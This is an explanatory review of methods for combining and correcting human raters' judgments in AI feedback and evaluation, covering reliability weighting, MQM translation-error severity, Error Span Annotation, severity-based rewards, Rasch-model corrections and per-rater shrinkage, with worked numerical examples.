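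Comparisons within one person's rewards are safer. If a user gives more reward under one policy than under another, she prefers it, whatever her scale. Shelton therefore lets each person's rewards determine what she wants, and gives everyone the same amount of influence over what happens. The algorithm works roughly like this:

1. Try many policies and record each user's average reward under each one.
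2. Estimate each user's ideal policy and how much each situation matters to her, on the assumption that her reward falls as the agent departs from that ideal.
3. Give every user who is present one unit of voting power to divide among situations and actions. In each situation, the agent chooses an action with a probability equal to its share of the votes there.
4. For each user, find the votes that would serve her best given the votes of the others. Repeat until nobody's votes change.

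The end point is a Nash equilibrium, in which no user can do better by changing only her own votes. The estimate in step 2 includes an offset and a multiplier for each user, which removes constant differences in severity or scale use. Differences in error weight remain because they change the ideal policy.

The algorithm stores ideal policies rather than votes because votes depend on who else is in the room. Suppose one user wants only action 1 and another wants an even mix of actions 1 and 2. The second user's best response is to vote entirely for action 2, which produces the even mix she wants. If the first user leaves and the agent keeps using her old vote, it will always take action 2, even though she wants an even mix. Recomputing her vote from her stored ideal policy gives her that mix without new training.

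Shelton tested the method on simulated problems. In one, an agent stands in a corridor with a one-way door at each end. One user rewards it for going through the left door and the other for going through the right. After either door, the agent walks a loop back to the middle. If the designers add up the rewards, both loops earn the same amount, so the agent can circle on the left forever and ignore the second user. Averaging the two ideal policies also works badly, because everywhere in the corridor one user wants left and the other wants right, so the agent moves back and forth near the middle. With Shelton's method, both users put most of their votes on the middle square. The agent picks a direction at random there, completes that loop quickly, and picks again.

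Shelton adds that no user could gain by lying about her rewards, but the equilibrium doesn't guarantee this. It ensures only that a user can't gain by changing her own votes while the others' votes stay fixed. False rewards would change the agent's estimate of what she wants, and the other users' votes would then change in response. The simulated users were also much easier to learn from than people. In the corridor they gave consistent rewards throughout 100,000 steps, whereas Cobot received feedback from 254 people on 3,171 actions.

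### Weighting raters by how often they are right

Giving raters equal influence makes sense for roll calls but less sense for factual errors, where a rater who guessed would have as much say as one who checked the facts. An older method gives more weight to reliable raters, and it can do so even when nobody knows the right answers.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where observers may disagree and the true answer is unavailable. In a talk about labeling web pages for advertisers, Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, breaks the method into four steps:

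1. Take the majority answer on each item as the provisional truth.
2. Use it to estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no".
3. Estimate the truth again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the simplest case, a rater is right with probability p whether the true answer is yes or no. Her vote then multiplies the odds in favor of her answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).

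| How often the rater is right | Effect of her vote on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 20% | × 0.25 | −1.39 |

One rater who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. The one rater's vote multiplies the odds by 9, while each of the five votes multiplies them by 1.5, for a total of about 7.6. A sixth such rater would raise the total to 11.4, enough to outweigh the one. This assumes the raters make mistakes independently. If all six had misread the same instruction, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

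Ipeirotis points out that a single accuracy figure can also be misleading. Suppose 10% of chatbot answers contain a serious error. A rater who passes every answer without reading it is right 90% of the time and gets a weight of 2.20. A strict rater who catches every serious error but also flags 20% of the good answers is right only 82% of the time and gets a weight of 1.52. Dawid and Skene's full method avoids this mistake by keeping separate error rates for good and bad answers. The first rater is as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one, so those passes get no weight. The strict rater is five times as likely to flag a bad answer as a good one, and her pass shows that an answer is good.

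### Reliability weights for live trainers

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, applied the idea to live training. Their agent counts how many times each trainer has called an action right, subtracts how many times she has called it wrong, and multiplies the difference by ln(C/(1 − C)), where C is its estimate of how often she is correct. It estimates C by comparing her feedback with what it has learned from the game's score.

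They tested it on a small version of Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20% and 90% of the time and commented only occasionally. The estimates settled near the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80%, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what she advised.

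That works for a trainer who is consistently wrong about everything, but not for one like Rita, whose stricter standard for errors changes only some of her verdicts. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating reliability separately for groups of situations, but leave this for future work.

In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) designed a system for the many tasks that have no score to check trainers against. They call it the first to combine advice from multiple trainers, though Cobot had done so 22 years earlier. Every trainer starts with a trust value of 0.5. After each action, the system combines the trainers' yes-or-no verdicts, then raises the trust of those who agreed with the combined verdict and lowers the trust of those who didn't. Trust changes more when the combined verdict is more decisive.

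In a test with 1,000 questions and 50 simulated trainers, this method was almost always more accurate than a simple majority vote. The exception was when all the trainers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time, which left the method no differences in reliability to use. On a grid where an agent had to avoid cliffs, five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average brought it to about 90% of the best solution, compared with about 70% for a single trainer. The method assumes that more than half of the trainers are better than chance. Simulated trainers can easily meet this condition because their mistakes are random, but real trainers may not, since they may make the same mistakes as each other.

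### When the strict minority is right

When several raters miss the same errors, the best raters can look like the worst. Suppose five people review 100 chatbot answers. Two are strict and check every claim, while three are lenient and skim.

| Answers | Two strict raters | Three lenient raters |
|---|---|---|
| 70 with no errors | Pass | Pass |
| 10 with an obvious error | Flag | Flag |
| 20 with a subtle error | Flag | Pass |

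The strict raters are right every time. But if an algorithm starts with the majority answer, it counts their 20 extra flags as mistakes and estimates that they are right 80% of the time and that the lenient raters are always right. Even if it caps the lenient raters' estimated accuracy at 99%, their three votes on a subtle error have a combined weight of 13.8, against 2.8 for the two strict raters, so the wrong answer wins by a much wider margin than in the original three-to-two vote.

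Guo and colleagues' system would begin to do the same. If the first answer contained a subtle error, the lenient verdict would win by 60% to 40%. Trust in the strict raters would fall from 0.50 to 0.45 and trust in the lenient raters would rise to 0.55, although nobody had checked the answer.

Dawid and Skene's separate error rates don't reliably solve the problem either. With the counts in the table, their model fits the data better if the strict raters are right, but a procedure that starts from the majority answer never reaches that solution. With 60 sound answers and 20 obvious errors instead, the model fits better if the lenient raters are right, even though the strict raters are equally correct in both cases and only the number of obvious errors has changed.

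Part of the problem is that the model assumes a given rater is equally likely to misjudge every bad answer, however hard the error is to spot. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds the difficulty of each item to the model, among other changes. The new model describes the skimmers better, but it still infers a consensus, which may still match the skimmers' ratings.

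In practice, developers can solve this by mixing in gold-standard items, whose correct ratings they already know, and scoring the raters on those. Ten sound answers and ten with subtle errors would be enough here. The strict raters would get all 20 right, while the lenient raters would get 10 right, no better than chance, and their weight would fall to zero. But if the developers chose only obvious errors, all five raters would rate every item correctly and the strict minority would remain outvoted.

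In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study how many of these control items a project needs when workers estimate quantities such as prices. Using more control items helps measure each worker's reliability and bias better, but leaves less of the budget for the project's main questions.

Someone also has to supply the known answers. Han and colleagues describe gold standards as "often biased and almost always noisy". Walter and Irwig, writing about medical observers, warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because her mistakes will distort the error rates of everyone compared with her. If a lenient expert in the chatbot example marked the ten subtle errors as acceptable, the scores would reverse and the strict raters would get a weight of zero.

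## Translators who mark the same mistake as minor or major

A rater who gives an answer a single score has to decide how much each error counts. Machine-translation researchers have tried to standardize that decision with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that grew out of two European Union projects. Professional translators highlight each error in a translation, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and choose a severity level. A fixed table then converts their marks into points, so in principle every rater uses the same error weights.

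Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that later researchers adopted:

| Mark | Points | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A matter of taste, not an error |
| Minor, punctuation | 0.1 | Wrong quotation marks or spacing |
| Minor, all others | 1 | Readers would notice it, but it wouldn't mislead them |
| Major | 5 | It may mislead readers, or it is in a prominent place |
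| Non-translation | 25 | The text is too garbled to separate the errors |

The score for a segment, usually one sentence, is the sum of the points for its errors, so a lower score is better. Raters mark at most five errors per segment.

The MQM standard's suggested weights were 10 points for a major error and 100 for a critical one. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they expected raters to disagree about where it began. They then tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5, which best balanced stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. They didn't measure whether a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

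### What one disputed word does to the score

Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Chinese-English Machine Translation of Emotion-Loaded Microblog Texts*, give a real example of a disputed error. A Chinese post meant "Scared me to death", but its writer used a slang term for "me" that literally means "baby". Google Translate produced "Scared the baby to death". One rater marked the error as minor and the other as major. (The raters were judging only errors that affected emotion.)

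With the weights above, the first rater's score for the sentence is 1 and the second's is 5. The average is 3, which is also the score for a translation with three minor errors, though neither rater found three errors.

Averaging also gives the stricter rater more influence. Suppose two raters call the error in the "baby" translation minor (1 point) and a third calls it major (5 points). The average penalty is 2.33. A rival translation that all three raters mark with two minor errors gets a penalty of 2. Two of the three raters prefer the "baby" translation, by 1 point to 2, but the average ranks it lower. If the penalty for a major error were less than 4 points, the average would rank the "baby" translation higher, as the majority does.

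### How far apart professional raters are

Freitag and colleagues used 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. For each language pair, they collected ten translations of every segment, two or three of them by humans, and hired six professional translators as raters. Three raters marked each segment, with documents assigned in rotation to all 20 possible groups of three. Each rater marked all ten translations of their documents in random order, without knowing which system had produced each one.

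Since the raters had similar amounts of similar material, their average scores should have been close. Freitag and colleagues report that all the English-German raters were within 20% of the mean and all the Chinese-English raters within 30%. The 20% figure is slightly too low, because the strictest English-German rater, rater 3, gave 2.45 points per segment, 23% above the mean. The most permissive, rater 1, gave 1.69, 15% below the mean. For Chinese-English, the strictest was rater 5 at 6.27 points (26% above the mean) and the most permissive was rater 4 at 3.50 (29% below).

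The 0.76-point gap between the English-German extremes is larger than the 0.46-point gap between the best machine system and the sixth-best of the seven. Each rater marked every system, however. If rater 1 had marked only one system and rater 3 only another, the difference between the raters could have been mistaken for a difference between the systems.

Severity also varied by type of error. The table shows each English-German rater's points as a multiple of the group's average.

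| Rater | Accuracy | Fluency | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Rater 2 looks mildly lenient overall but was the most lenient of the six on accuracy and the strictest on fluency. Scaling up all of this rater's points to match the average total would raise accuracy to only 0.76 and fluency to 1.41, even further from the others. Such differences in error weight remain despite the fixed table meant to prevent them, because raters still choose which errors to mark and how severe to call them.

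### Whether, where and how serious

Two raters can disagree about whether a translation contains an error, where the error is, or how serious it is. Qian and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between two raters on about 550 posts. It was 0.67 on whether there was an error, 0.51 on its type and 0.37 on its severity. When one of the raters marked 100 posts again two months later, agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.90, 0.90 and 0.76. Much of the disagreement between the two raters about severity was about whether there was an error at all, because they differed most often over whether a post had a minor error or none.

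Groups of raters can differ widely in how many errors they find, even when they call a similar share of them minor. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, hired MQM raters to mark English-German translations that WMT's own raters had already marked. The new group found 0.53 errors per segment and the WMT group found 3.37, more than six times as many, yet both groups called about two-thirds of their errors minor. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different raters, though the marking software also differed. The gap is much larger than the one Freitag and colleagues found, where the strictest English-German rater exceeded the mean by 23%.

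The same paper has figures on location. When the new MQM raters repeated the task after two months, only 29% of errors overlapped with one of the same rater's earlier marks, even by a single character, and 17% overlapped and also had the same severity. Between the two groups, the figures were 50% and 24%. (The WMT group's many marks made overlap more likely.)

When marks from the two groups overlapped, their severity matched a little under half the time. If both groups had assigned severities at random, two-thirds minor and one-third major, 56% would have matched. This comparison is rough because errors that both groups noticed may include a larger share of major ones. Still, these figures provide little evidence that raters who find the same error agree on its severity.

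Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* after reading through another large set of marks. They suspected that most of the differences arose because some raters had harsher standards for "minor" and "major" than others, not because raters did the task incorrectly.

Asking raters which translation is better doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement. In *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), six experts compared 40 translations by GPT-4 with 40 by professionals. Any two experts picked the same winner between 50% and 83% of the time, with an average of 62%. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

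### Sharing out the work and rescaling the scores

Riley and colleagues looked for ways to assign work to raters that would reduce the effect of their differences on the results. They took data in which three raters had marked every translation, simulated many studies that each used only some of the marks, and checked whether studies with the same design gave the same results. Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that every statistically significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in a repeat of that study.

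Giving one rater all the systems' translations of the same document produced the biggest improvement. For English-German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. The rater's severity then largely cancels out, as it does in a pairwise comparison.

Giving raters equal workloads made English-German studies more stable, but English-Chinese studies were more stable when a few raters did most of the rating. The English-Chinese raters disagreed more about individual documents but ranked the systems more similarly overall, so it mattered less which of them did the rating. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, together with clear guidelines and training to reduce the differences between raters.

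Riley and colleagues also tried three ways to normalize scores after the marking was finished. The best was the z-score, which subtracts a rater's average from each of her scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of her scores. Like the offset and multiplier in Shelton's method, z-scores don't remove differences in how raters weight errors, such as those of Freitag and colleagues' rater 2. Z-scores helped most when the work had been badly assigned and less when each rater had marked all the systems' versions of a document, so Riley and colleagues recommend them only weakly.

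With a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. Single ratings work for comparing systems because rater differences can average out over hundreds of segments. In training data, though, a disputed sentence with a single rating would score 1 or 5 depending on who read it, with no record of the disagreement.

### Does a second rater correct the marks or just accept them?

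A second rater could also check the first one's work. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), three professional translators first marked errors in the translations of each news document from scratch. One then revised her own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Raters also revised marks made by automatic systems. They could delete, change or add marks, and nobody told them where the existing marks came from.

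| Existing English-German marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | New marks per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 10% | 6% | 83% | 41 |
| Another rater's | 21% | 12% | 67% | 55 |
| An automatic system's | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202 |

The Chinese-English results followed the same pattern. Even raters revising their own work added far more marks than they deleted, so the main benefit of revising was finding errors they had missed.

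Keeping two-thirds of another rater's marks could mean that the reviser agreed with them or deferred to the other rater. To test this, the researchers planted false major errors in one document per language pair, on words that none of the three raters had marked. Revisers left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German. The median rater kept 9% and 14% respectively, but one English-German rater kept 79%. Most raters were clearly checking the marks, but a few mostly accepted them.

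The agreement figures also suggest that raters who revised someone else's marks did more than copy them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl mark the same document, and Ben then revises Carl's marks. If Ben accepted them all unchanged, the revised marks would agree with Ana's no better than Carl's originals did. But agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, rose from 57.6% to 61.3% in the English-German data and from 53.6% to 54.9% in the Chinese-English data. When Ana had also revised her own marks, their agreement with Ben's revision of Carl's reached 65.9% in English-German and 56.6% in Chinese-English.

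This is good evidence that revision catches missed errors, but weaker evidence about severity. A false error on a randomly chosen word is easy to reject, but a reviser who sees a real mistake marked "major" may let the rating stand even if she would have called the mistake minor. Riley and colleagues count changes of severity, category and position together, so their figures don't show how often this happened.

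Yan and colleagues also had two new experts correct the earlier marks in a second round. The researchers credit this process for their relatively high agreement, with an average kappa of 0.32 for segments, against 0.21 for Freitag and colleagues' English-German marks. But if both experts started from the same marks, they could agree by leaving most of them alone. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing marks from people who had not seen each other's work.

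### Error Span Annotation: marks plus an overall score

Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler method than full MQM. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters highlight errors and call them minor or major, but don't assign categories. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 while looking at their marks, so the score normally comes from the rater rather than a fixed table.

In ESA, raters score the sentence themselves, so they can make adjustments that the table can't. In one translation, the system had picked the wrong German verb for "enter", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The rater marked both words, and an MQM formula would have counted two errors. In ESA the rater could treat them as one mistake, and she gave the sentence 70. But this freedom also brings back differences in how raters weigh errors, how harsh they are and how they use the scale, which the table was meant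 to remove.

Kocmi and colleagues tested the method on English-German translations from 12 systems and a human translator. Two groups of ESA raters correlated better with each other (0.48) than the new MQM raters did with the WMT group (0.28). However, the ESA groups used the same software, while the MQM groups used different software and differed sixfold in how many errors they marked. ESA also did worse than MQM on one measure of agreement, although Kocmi and colleagues say it did better on all of them. When raters repeated the task after two months, the rank correlation between their old and new scores was 0.15 with ESA and 0.21 with MQM.

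Other results favor ESA more clearly. ESA and the new MQM marks each ordered 95% of pairs of systems the same way as the WMT group's marks, but ESA was faster, typically taking 34 seconds per segment instead of 49. ESA's overall score also matched the WMT group's scores for individual segments better than a score calculated from the ESA marks with the usual 5-to-1 weights. The rank correlations were 0.23 for the overall score and 0.17 for the calculated score in the first ESA group, and 0.25 and 0.24 in the second.

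ESA raters marked errors less completely than MQM raters. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM raters, but highlighted the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76%. Developers who train on overall scores may therefore prefer ESA, but those who reward or penalize individual words have reason to prefer MQM.

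### Severity marks as rewards

A translation model produces too many sentences during reinforcement learning for people to mark them all, so developers use automatic markers. In *The Devil is in the Errors*, Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) prompted large language models to list major and minor errors, then deducted roughly 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Their best models found more than half of the words people marked as part of major errors.

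In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) turned such marks into rewards. They used xCOMET, a model that predicts the location and severity of errors in a translation. Each word inside an error gets a reward that depends on the error's severity, and every other word gets the reward for correct text. A "severity map" sets these values.

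They compared five maps by training the translation model NLLB on English to French. The last column gives the score from COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality. The model scored 84.93 before this training and 86.01 after ordinary fine-tuning on human translations, which preceded the reinforcement learning.

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
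| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| The researchers' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| The researchers' own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The standard MQM weights did not improve on fine-tuning and did only slightly better than the binary map, which ignores severity. The researchers' own map gained more than a point. The reversed MQM map left the model worse than it was before fine-tuning, even though it still rewards correct words most and critical errors least.

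Ramos and colleagues conclude that rewards should change gradually from one severity to the next. Gradual change can't be the whole explanation for their results, because their map in reverse has equally small steps and brought no gain. The maps also differ in the overall size of the rewards and in whether a typical word earns or loses points, which could encourage longer or shorter translations. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, and it covers one model and one language pair.

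The choice of map also determines how much a dispute about severity matters. In "Scared the baby to death", suppose the error covers "the baby". With the MQM map, the total penalty for those two words is 2 points if the error is minor and 10 if it is major. With the researchers' own map, the penalty is 8 or 12 points compared with correct words. Changing the label from minor to major therefore multiplies the penalty by 5 with the MQM map and by 1.5 with the researchers' map. With the smaller increase, it matters less whether raters choose "minor" or "major", and relatively more whether they mark the error at all. The length of the highlight also matters, because every word in it carries a penalty, whereas an MQM score is the same however many words the rater highlights.

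Word-level rewards did less well in human ratings than on automatic measures. Two professional translators scored 200 English-German segments from 0 to 100. Their average scores were 66.9 and 56.1 for training with rewards for individual words, and 66.8 and 57.6 for training with one xCOMET reward per sentence. In a second test, with another model and texts of varied length, word-level rewards scored 2.3 points higher. The two translators in the first test also showed ordinary differences in severity and in how they used the scale. One gave the human reference translations an average of 76.0 and the other 60.0, and the first translator's averages for the five sets of translations covered a range more than twice as wide as the second's.

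An automatic marker can also be more lenient than any of the people it replaces. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that two markers based on language models found only 20% and 22% of the errors that people had marked, and about 40% of the severe ones. If developers used such a marker for training, most of the errors that people had noticed would earn the same reward as correct text. The human raters in that study used five severity levels. To calculate MQM scores, the researchers dropped level 1 (negligible or arguable errors), treated levels 2 and 3 as minor, and treated levels 4 and 5 as major. A one-step disagreement between levels 3 and 4 can therefore change the penalty fivefold.

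Some newer translation models don't use a severity table as the reward. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, bases half the reward on ChrF++, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation, and half on MetricX, a model that predicts a quality score. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that combines a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit. The penalty for a major error then depends on the scoring models' training, and developers can't adjust it by changing its weight from 5 to 3.

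## Correcting for strict and lenient raters of summaries

A fixed penalty table doesn't make translators find the same errors, and a written penalty rule didn't make raters find the same errors when OpenAI collected ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality. A summary with any statement that the article didn't support, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A substantial unsupported statement meant a 4, and a completely wrong summary got a 1.

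Under the rule, the rater still had to notice the statement, decide whether it was unsupported or just a loose paraphrase, and judge whether it was substantial. The rule also covered only the accuracy scale, so raters could give accuracy as much weight as they liked when scoring overall quality.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) re-analyzed these ratings, which OpenAI had published. The data covers 639 articles and 19 systems, including human-written reference summaries and a baseline that copies an article's first three sentences. At least two raters had scored 371 of the summaries, and their agreement was poor to moderate.

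| Scale | Quadratic weighted kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

On accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, differed by one point in 8.9% of cases, and differed by two or more in 22.6%. One-point differences are usually more common than larger ones, and the penalty rule probably explains why they weren't here. A rater who found an unsupported statement could give at most 5, while one who missed it would often give a 7. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s and few low scores. Raters 4, 10 and 12 did not follow this pattern.

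### The many-facet Rasch model

To separate the quality of a summary from the habits of its rater, they used the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre developed in the late 1980s for assessments that depend on judges. For output n, scale i and rater j, it gives the odds of a score of k rather than k − 1:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θn − δi − ρj − τjk

- θn is the quality of the output. Higher quality makes the higher score more likely.
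- δi is the difficulty of the scale. If good scores are harder to get for coverage than for coherence, coverage has the higher δ.
- ρj is the rater's severity, which lowers her scores for every output and on every scale.
- τjk is the rater's threshold for moving from k − 1 to k. Each rater has her own set of thresholds, which describe her scale use.

With only two categories, pass and fail, and with δ and τ set to zero, the formula becomes

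P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − ρ)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the rater's severity in place of the second answer's reward. A lenient rater with severity −0.5 passes an output of quality 1 with probability 0.82, while a strict rater with severity 1 passes it with probability 0.50. The lenient rater would pass an output half the time if its quality were −0.5, so the same pass rate can come from outputs whose quality differs by 1.5.

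The thresholds matter when there are more than two categories. On a three-point scale, an output whose other terms are all zero gets the middle score 79% of the time from a rater with thresholds of −2 and 2, but only 45% of the time from one with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate a preference for the middle of the scale. (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish state the opposite in one sentence, but their measure, the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, correctly increases with this preference.) *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which also covers ratings of summaries, uses a simpler version in which all raters in a group share thresholds. That version corrects for severity but not for differences in how individual raters use the scale.

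The model would correct well for Paul, who takes 2 points off every answer. But it has no term for how much a rater deducts per error, so it would give Rita, who deducts more for each one, a single intermediate severity. That would correct her scores on faulty answers too little and her scores on sound answers too much.

### Why raters need to score the same outputs

If Nora scores one set of summaries and Paul scores another, the model can't separate Paul's severity from the quality of the summaries he scored. Adding 1 to his severity and 1 to the quality of each of those summaries leaves quality minus severity (θ − ρ) unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. If Nora also scores one of those summaries, raising its quality changes the prediction for her score, and her actual score can then be evidence against the change.

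The model can also compare raters indirectly. If Nora and Paul rate some of the same summaries, and Paul and Rita both rate some others, the model can compare Nora with Rita. But a single shared summary gives a very uncertain estimate. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with plenty of overlap between raters.

Many of the OpenAI summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish considered the raters sufficiently linked because some summaries had several raters and different raters had scored summaries of the same article. They couldn't estimate a joint model with the system as an extra term, so they fitted the model to each system separately. Within one system, raters are linked directly by the summaries that several of them scored. There were 371 of these across 19 systems, or only about 20 per system.

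Fitting each system separately also gives each its own zero point. If zero is the average severity of a system's raters, a system that happened to get only strict raters will still look worse than it is. Comparing the systems requires a common zero, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't explain how they set one.

### How the ranking changed

T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average score. A smaller model trained on news summaries came second, and a model of that size trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, that human-feedback model and an even smaller one moved ahead of every other model and the human-written reference summaries. T5 and the news-trained model followed them.

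Some of this change came from the statistical method rather than from correcting for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a partial credit model, which turns scores into estimates of quality but has no terms for raters. That alone moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second.

They attribute the rest to harsh raters. The people who scored the larger human-feedback model, especially Rater 10, were severe and tended to use the middle of the scale. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so being equally severe towards every system would barely have affected the ranking. A large change in the ranking suggests that raters covered the systems unevenly or were harsher on some than on others. The estimates do show that the same rater's severity varied between systems, so some of Rater 10's estimated severity may be a low opinion of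 those particular summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. They note that many estimates of scale use are based on small samples and that four scales are few for this kind of model. They want to check the results with a larger set of ratings and more scales.

The ratings were test scores for finished systems. OpenAI had trained its reward model on pairwise comparisons, where a rater's severity cancels out, so the re-analysis isn't evidence that strict raters harmed the training. It matters more for developers who train on absolute ratings, because they could train on the corrected quality estimates instead. It also matters when developers choose between training methods, because T5 scored higher in the raw averages but human feedback scored higher after the correction.

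### A hate-speech model trained on corrected scores

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used the same kind of model to produce training data. They collected 50,070 social media comments and recruited 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers to rate them. The workers answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide.

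The researchers planned the assignments in advance so that a chain of shared comments connected every worker to every other. Each worker rated 26 comments. Six came from a small reference set that covered the whole range from supportive to genocidal. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four workers.

Agreement was still low. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 for every question. Yet Kennedy and colleagues estimated both the comments' scores and the workers' severity with a reliability of 94%, so only about 6% of the variation in the estimates was measurement error.

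In this corpus, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" worker is reluctant to call comments hateful. On a task where raters look for faults, the rater with the highest severity in the formula may flag the fewest.

Kennedy and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict a worker's answers from the text of a comment and that worker's severity. As Sachdeva and colleagues point out, developers can set the severity to any value after training to get a stricter or more lenient reading of a new comment. The best version had an average error of 0.849, compared with 0.861 for a network that predicted the corrected hate-speech score directly. Both networks learned from data the Rasch model had already processed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction itself helped.

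### PEBS: a separate correction for each rater

Developers can also correct for raters after training the reward model. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, leaves the reward model unchanged and converts its output into each rater's own scale:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset captures how severe or lenient the rater is, and the slope captures how she uses the scale. The Rasch model for the hate-speech corpus has no such slopes. In an earlier version of their paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), Kennedy and colleagues rejected models that give each question its own slope, because the questions' curves would then cross. Raters' lines can also cross. One rater may be stricter than another on poor answers and more lenient on good ones, so a single severity figure can't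 describe the difference.

A slope and an offset estimated from a few ratings may be mostly noise. PEBS therefore moves each estimate towards the population mean:

corrected estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × population mean

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true values across raters (not the threshold in the Rasch model), and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. If offsets have a variance of 100 across raters and a single rating has a noise variance of 400, V is 100 after four ratings and 25 after sixteen. ω is then 0.5 after four ratings and 0.8 after sixteen, so a rater who seems to score 12 points below the mean gets an offset 6 points below it in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

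Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot replies judged by about 1,500 people from 75 countries. PRISM suits this purpose because each person has a permanent identifier. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in predicting the scores that 1,394 of these people gave on a 100-point scale.

| Correction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
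| Separate slope and offset, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate slope and offset, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using the same line for everyone, and by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. On PRISM, most of the gain came from treating raters separately, and shrinkage added a little more. When Raj used raters' earlier scores to predict their later ones, the reduction was still 7.55%, so raters' scoring habits were fairly stable. These habits had little to do with demographics. Of the six characteristics Raj checked, only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

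Correcting only the offsets on PRISM reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offset gain appeared even when the rewards were shuffled so that they carried no information about the replies. The gain therefore comes from knowing how generously each person rates, which doesn't help identify the better reply.

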